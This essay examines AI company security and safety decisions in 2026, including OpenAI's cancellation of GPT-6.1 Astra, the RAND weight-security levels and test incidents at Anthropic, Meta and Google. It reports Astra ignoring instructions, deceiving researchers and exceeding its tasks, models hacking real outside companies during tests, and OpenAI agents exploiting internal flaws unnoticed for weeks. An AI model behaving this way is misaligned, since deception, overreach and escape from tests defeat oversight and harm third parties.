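OpenAI gave up more by canceling GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and expected to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar. Businesses would not want to buy an agent like that, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel it. The decision also had nothing to do with protecting the company's technology from theft, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI was strict about who could read its code.

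Not every delay was management's own idea. In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model Over Security*. OpenAI may also already have been committed to the pauses that followed the July attack. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that safety experts argued the models involved might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy called for a temporary halt.

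The table sets out the known cases in which caution would have slowed OpenAI down.

| Date | What would have slowed the work | What OpenAI did | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More spending on safety, as Kokotajlo asked | Not much, by his account | None |
| 2025 | Longer safety testing of o3 | Shortened testing, by an unnamed person's account | Demand |
| Months before July 2026 | Better monitoring of new models in tests | Kept to the schedule | Release dates |
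| August 2026 | Stricter controls on research with agents | Paused research, including some training | The Hugging Face attack |
| August 2026 | More safeguards for Astra | Postponed its release to September | Possible misuse by hackers |
| September 2026 | Misconduct by GPT-6.1 Astra in tests | Cancelled its release | Safety |

Management put speed first in all three conflicts before the attack, but in none of the three afterwards. The change could equally reflect new priorities after a shock or a new estimate of the danger. Only the monitoring request and the August controls concern security in the strict sense, and none of the reported reasons refers to a rival.

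The early cases are also the ones critics chose to talk about. If executives had approved 18 of 20 requests for stricter controls in a year, only the two employees who were refused would have had a reason to call a reporter. Six cases can show that speed sometimes came before security, but not how often.

### What the three companies have promised

RAND, an American research institute, published a scale for comparing how well AI companies protect their model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five levels, each defined by the attackers a company could probably stop:

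- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is easiest.
- Level 3: criminal groups and insiders.
- Level 4: the ordinary operations of the most capable state-backed hackers.
- Level 5: those hackers' top-priority operations. RAND judged this level out of reach at the time and expected companies to need government help to get there.

The OpenAI warnings concerned different levels of the scale. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted protection against foreign states, which means level 4 or 5. The weaknesses William Saunders described, which let insiders copy GPT-4, would be a failure at level 3. Management could reasonably have told Aschenbrenner that he was asking for the impossible, but that would have been a poor answer to Saunders.

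Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its own policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. The February 2025 version recommended level 2 for models that could give attackers substantial help with hacking, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google added that whether it followed the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar rules.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would protect the weights of its strongest model against most outside attackers, including criminal groups. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically targeted the company, so the promise did not meet level 4 and only partly met level 3. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

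OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed security controls for models with dangerous abilities, but didn't tie them to RAND's security levels. That makes OpenAI's promise harder to compare with Google's and Anthropic's, though not necessarily weaker. None of the three documents shows what level a company has reached.

Google's condition matters more here than its numbers because in it Google openly acknowledges that what competitors do affects how much protection it will adopt. Anthropic comes close to acknowledging the same when it distinguishes between acting alone and acting together. Reuters' sources accused OpenAI's management of thinking in much the same way.

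### What has gone wrong at Google and Anthropic

Google has suffered the kind of theft that OpenAI's employees feared. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm, as Fortune (2024) noted. According to the indictment, Ding began copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Google did not discover this until late 2023. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

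Google was a much larger company than OpenAI and had far more experience defending itself against state-backed hackers, yet Ding, one of its engineers, was able to copy files for a year. A similar failure at OpenAI would not by itself prove that management had neglected security for the sake of speed. Ding's case also doesn't show that Google's executives had rejected a control that would have stopped him.

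Anthropic had at least two kinds of security problems in 2026. In April it limited Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a small group of large companies because it feared that hackers would exploit it. A few unauthorised users got access anyway, according to *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had hacked outside companies during tests. Its staff, like OpenAI's, did not notice at first. Anthropic said it had stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems.

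The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all three hacking cases had the same cause. Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests, had set them up wrongly and left the models with internet access. The same mistake affected Meta, whose model was supposed to attack a fictitious company but broke into a real one with the same name on its website. The four incidents are therefore closer to a single failure, and they don't show that four separate teams were rushing. But Anthropic and Meta were responsible for checking that their own tests were cut off from the internet, and a quick attempt to connect from inside the test environment would probably have revealed the error.

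OpenAI's failure was harder to prevent than a wrong setting, because its agents found unknown flaws in the company's own systems. But it was worse in some ways. OpenAI's staff did not realise for weeks what the agents were doing, despite several warning signs, and executives had received a written warning. No similar warning has come to light in accounts of the Anthropic, Meta or Google cases. That could mean those companies listened to their staff, or that their staff have not talked to reporters.

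Google is not among the companies known to have had models escape from tests that summer. It may have isolated its tests better, run fewer of them, or disclosed less. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are known largely because the companies published them, so the lack of reports from Google is weak evidence that its security was better.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit and accused both of "gambling with our lives", according to Bot Mutiny, though his accusation is about danger from AI in general rather than stolen code. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, told The Washington Post that both companies were moving so fast that they were "not taking the time to do things well". Kokotajlo thought other AI companies were not much better than OpenAI, though he had not worked at Google or Anthropic. All three are critics of the industry, but Kokotajlo's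 view still carries weight because he had strong reason to single out OpenAI.

### Why a shared pressure is the better explanation

If OpenAI alone adds a security control that delays its work by a month, it falls a month behind Google and Anthropic, but if all three add it, none falls behind the others. A company can therefore want stricter security for everyone and still decline to go first. The companies have acted as if they see it this way. After its own incidents, Anthropic called for "stronger, shared standards" for test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to find a way to slow development if progress became too rapid.

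Release dates at an AI company depend partly on what rivals are about to release, so an executive who defends the schedule is defending the company's position against Google and Anthropic, whether or not he thinks of it that way. This is why OpenAI employees could sense competitive pressure in meetings where nobody mentioned a competitor. They could reasonably infer that competition was the motive, but an executive thinking mainly about customers, investors or a promise to the sales team could have defended the schedule too.

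Competitive pressure doesn't excuse executives' decision to keep testing on schedule after employees had told them that monitoring was inadequate. A company under the same pressure could have chosen otherwise. Better monitoring was also one of the less burdensome measures available. OpenAI later estimated that it takes about a fifth as much computing as running the model, and it wouldn't have prevented any research or deterred any recruits. OpenAI's management may have been no more hurried than its rivals', but in this case it rejected a protection that it could have adopted without losing to them.
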